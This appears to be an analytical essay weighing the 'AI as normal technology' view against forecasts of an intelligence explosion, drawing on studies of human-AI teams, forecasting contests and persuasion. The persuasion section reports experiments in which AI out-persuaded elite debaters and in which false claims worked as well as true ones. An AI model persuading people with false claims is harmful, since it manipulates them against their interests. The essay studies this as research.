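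An experiment could help show whether experts can learn to understand results that an AI system has found and that they cannot yet follow. Researchers could give several groups of experts months or years to study such results, with the clearest explanations that people and machines could write. The experts would then try to solve new problems that required the same ideas, without help from AI. The problems would have to be new because someone can check each line of a proof, or repeat an explanation, without understanding it.

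If people's performance on the new problems kept improving with study, even slowly, their original difficulty would seem to be one of speed or memory. If it stopped improving at a low level while the AI system solved the problems easily, that would be evidence that the system could understand ideas people cannot. The evidence would be stronger if several groups with different training failed in the same way and better explanations made no difference. Failure could never prove that people were unable to understand an idea, because a later teacher might still succeed. If people did come to understand it, they might still be unable to understand the next one.

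## Human progress with little biological change, and what it implies for AI

Human brains have changed little between the time people hunted with stone tools and the time they flew to the Moon, so better brains cannot explain most of what people learned to do in between. Writers who agree on this draw opposite lessons for AI. Some conclude that tools and knowledge matter more than intelligence, and that people will adapt to AI as they did to electricity. Others think progress was limited by the number of researchers, which AI could multiply.

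### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a good definition of intelligence for comparing species, let alone a single scale. They think power over the environment is what matters. Like Bostrom, they suggest that people today are in a sense "superintelligent" by the standards of the distant past, and they attribute this to better knowledge and tools.

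Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they argue that AI systems need not gain power of their own as a result, because people can limit what the systems can access. They also expect AI to change the economy over decades, because developers first have to turn a new capability into products, and then organizations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and the productivity gains came nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

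This history shows that a new technology can take a long time to have much effect. It is weaker evidence that AI will remain a tool, because electric motors did not redesign the factories. If AI systems can do some of the redesigning, the delay could be shorter, though laws, buildings and habits would still take time to change. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the essay's prediction of slow adoption and five of its other claims.

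Narayanan and Kapoor's boldest claim is that there is no useful sense in which "AI is more intelligent than people acting ...". On one reading this is true by definition, because a person can always pass on an AI system's answer unchanged. It is a claim about human ability only if it means that the person improves the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They attribute this to the machine's speed, which they consider irrelevant in most other areas.

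### Counting research effort

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse drew the second lesson in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that technological progress has depended on human research effort, which grows by only about 4 percent a year. AI research effort, by their estimate, could grow much faster:

10 (efficiency of running a model) × 2.5 (computation available) = 25 times a year

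The factor of 10 comes from falling prices. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens. By early 2025, a faster and better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop. The factor of 2.5 comes from the growing supply of chips.

A 25-fold rise in a year is an increase of 2,400 percent, so MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI effort would grow 600 times faster than human effort. That ratio depends on measuring growth by the year. With monthly rates of 31 and 0.33 percent, it would be about 94. Doubling times make a fairer comparison. AI effort would double about every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years, so AI effort would still grow roughly 80 times as fast.

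All of this growth is in the amount of thinking, not its quality. A developer who finds a better way to train models can build a more capable model or run a model of the same quality more cheaply. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume for simplicity that all such gains go into running more copies. Including the threefold yearly gain from improvements made after the main training would raise total growth from 25 to 75 times a year. They do not estimate the effect of AI that thinks better than people, but they expect it to be large. They note that in some fields, exceptional researchers are hundreds of times as productive as peers with similar brains and education.

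The calculation also starts from the point where AI systems collectively match human researchers. Before then, extra copies may add little to the hardest work. If a model cannot recognize a flaw in an experiment, a million copies of it will probably miss it too. Even after AI systems match human researchers, copies of one model would share more blind spots than a million different people do.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in ten years to produce a century's worth of technological progress, allowing for discoveries becoming harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer increase the computation used for training, but effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. This is far more than required, even when they raise the requirement to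 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and equipment shortages.

That allowance is a guess, and the conclusion depends on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance much faster even if drug trials took as long as ever. If half of all fields moved 20 times as fast and the rest did not speed up, the average would be 10.5 times as fast. But fields depend on one another. For example, a thousand new battery designs are of little use until someone has built and tested them.

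The human record is consistent with their premise but can't prove it. The number of researchers grew in the same centuries as schools, instruments and trade did, so history alone can't show how much each contributed to progress.

### Whether the person still adds something

The disagreement is about whether research and other work will continue to need people. Suppose a laboratory's staff have 1,000 hours a week, and each piece of AI work takes an hour of their time to specify and check. The laboratory can complete 1,000 pieces a week, however many copies of the model it runs. If each piece takes a minute, it can complete 60,000. If the work needs no human time, only computing power and equipment limit it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect specifying and overseeing AI's work to become a growing share of people's jobs. MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth rates will translate into progress only if the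 human time needed for each piece of research shrinks almost to nothing.

Experiments can test part of this by measuring how well people and AI do separately and together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 percent of people without it. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

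Part of that deficit may be a statistical artifact, because choosing the better of two measured averages favors whichever was raised by chance. But the effect is probably small. If people and AI were equally good and each average came from 50 results, choosing the higher one would raise the baseline by only about 0.08 standard deviations.

Whether combining people with AI improves performance depends on which is better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro's group, which covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. The combination did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better.

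A capable person can make an AI system's results worse by overruling it. Suppose the system gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses right, and a doctor overrules it 20 times. Even if the doctor catches 6 of its 10 mistakes, the other 14 changes replace right answers with wrong ones, and the score falls to 82. To help, the doctor has to know when the system is likely to be wrong, which is a different skill from making diagnoses.

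As AI improves, it will be the stronger partner in more tasks, which counts against the idea that people will keep adding something. But Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring and automatic limits to having a person second-guess every decision, and few of these experiments test those methods. They expect that people asked to review every decision would approve them without real scrutiny, or that organizations requiring such review would lose out to less cautious competitors. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this was an exploratory comparison between studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

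People can still improve on a capable model's decisions in some settings. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants and a language model decided how much stock to order, with help from a standard ordering algorithm. People who also had the model's recommendations averaged 0.534 on the study's performance scale, compared with 0.484 for the better of the person and the model working separately. The gain is about 10 percent, though it comes from only three ordering problems.

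These experiments begin after someone has chosen the task and decided how to score it, so they leave out some of the work that people may keep longest. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google did not explain how much human work went into it. The five also acknowledged growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Specifying tasks may therefore remain an important human contribution for a while, but this example does not show that AI could not learn to do it.

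### The forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They think there are few real-world tasks in which AI can far outperform people, as it has in chess. In many others, they argue, chance makes some error unavoidable, and trained people already do about as well as anyone could. They predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans," especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

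They set no deadline for either prediction. They also admitted it was unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as forecasters' tendency to give probabilities that are consistently too high or too low.

In October 2025 the best human forecasters were still ahead of AI. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5. Lower scores are better, and these are half what they would be on the scale used in the Good Judgment Project. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

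The gap closed sooner on one benchmark. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgment about unusual events. Because a median combines the views of many experts, this is fairly close to a comparison with the teams that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

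But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts they are compared with are not updated. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute gives the same caveat. The institute planned to collect new superforecasts in fall 2026.

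On September 5, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centers, how far a hantavirus outbreak would spread and what crude oil would cost.

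The win counts against the prediction but does not refute it. The entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters and did not compete as organized teams, and only some of the questions were geopolitical. The scoring rewarded staying closest to the right answer for longest, which probably favors a program that can update its forecasts at any hour. The questions covered only about four months. A forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the companies in the competition, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. He still thinks AI is now close to skilled human forecasters, mainly because it can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

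Parity is also what one would expect if people and AI were both near the limit set by chance. Suppose an event really has a 70 percent probability. A forecaster who says 70 percent has an expected score of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

and nobody can do better without more information. A forecaster who says 60 percent has an expected score of 0.22, almost as good. When chance plays this large a part, even a perfect forecaster can gain little over a good one.

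Geopolitics leaves more room for skill than sports do. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that skilled forecasters improved on a simple baseline by 0.13 points on Metaculus questions, compared with 0.04 in sports. These gains show how much uncertainty people have already removed, but not how much they could still remove. If AI clearly beat new human forecasts, that would show people had not been near the limit.

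Policymakers often need conditional forecasts, such as how a change in the law would affect crime. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at these. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues for combining superforecasters with AI. The Cup was a loose test of that idea because human forecasters already use AI for research. An AI system still won. A proper test would give the same questions to superforecasters with AI and to the AI alone.

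### The persuasion prediction

The evidence on persuasion is stronger but further from the wording of the prediction. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with that of participants who had chatted with AI about a neutral topic:

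| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | 13 to 14 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practiced against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual human result in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI average.

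The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. In this setting, more output was enough for the AI to surpass every kind of human expert, without clear evidence that its arguments were better. Narayanan and Kapoor had treated speed as unimportant in most areas, and persuasion by text looks like an exception.

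In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected in 2025 to a similar test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. A smaller gift to a respected charity is not evidence that AI can make people act against their own interests, and people give up even less when they change their minds about a policy in a survey.

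The results therefore do not test the prediction, but they weaken the reason for it. If trained people were already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, AI should not have raised three times as much money as professionals. But the advantage may not last. After 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, the effect on donations had disappeared for both AI and human persuaders.

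The experiments also compared AI with people who were not allowed to use it. A canvasser who could paste in the AI's replies might have done as well as the AI. That would satisfy the claim about people acting with AI's help, but the canvasser would have contributed little. A team of debaters writing parts of each reply might also have narrowed the gap, but the researchers did not test this.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's replies

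Narayanan and Kapoor's replies to critics up to early June 2026 came before these persuasion results, the ForecastBench parity result and the Cup win. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they criticized people who had moved toward their view because GPT-5 was disappointing, saying that one product should not change anyone's expectations so much. By the same standard, one tournament should not settle the matter. But they had offered their predictions as a way to tell whether AI was behaving like a normal technology, so a series of results that contradict those predictions should count against their view.

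In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of slow economic change but not their view of the risks. They answered that the two arguments are separate. Businesses take time to adopt AI, but an attacker, such as a fraudster with a persuasive model, can misuse a new capability without waiting for an organization to change. Misuse succeeds or fails depending on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the capability, and Kapoor and Narayanan recommend investing in society's defenses instead of trying to keep AI out of reach.
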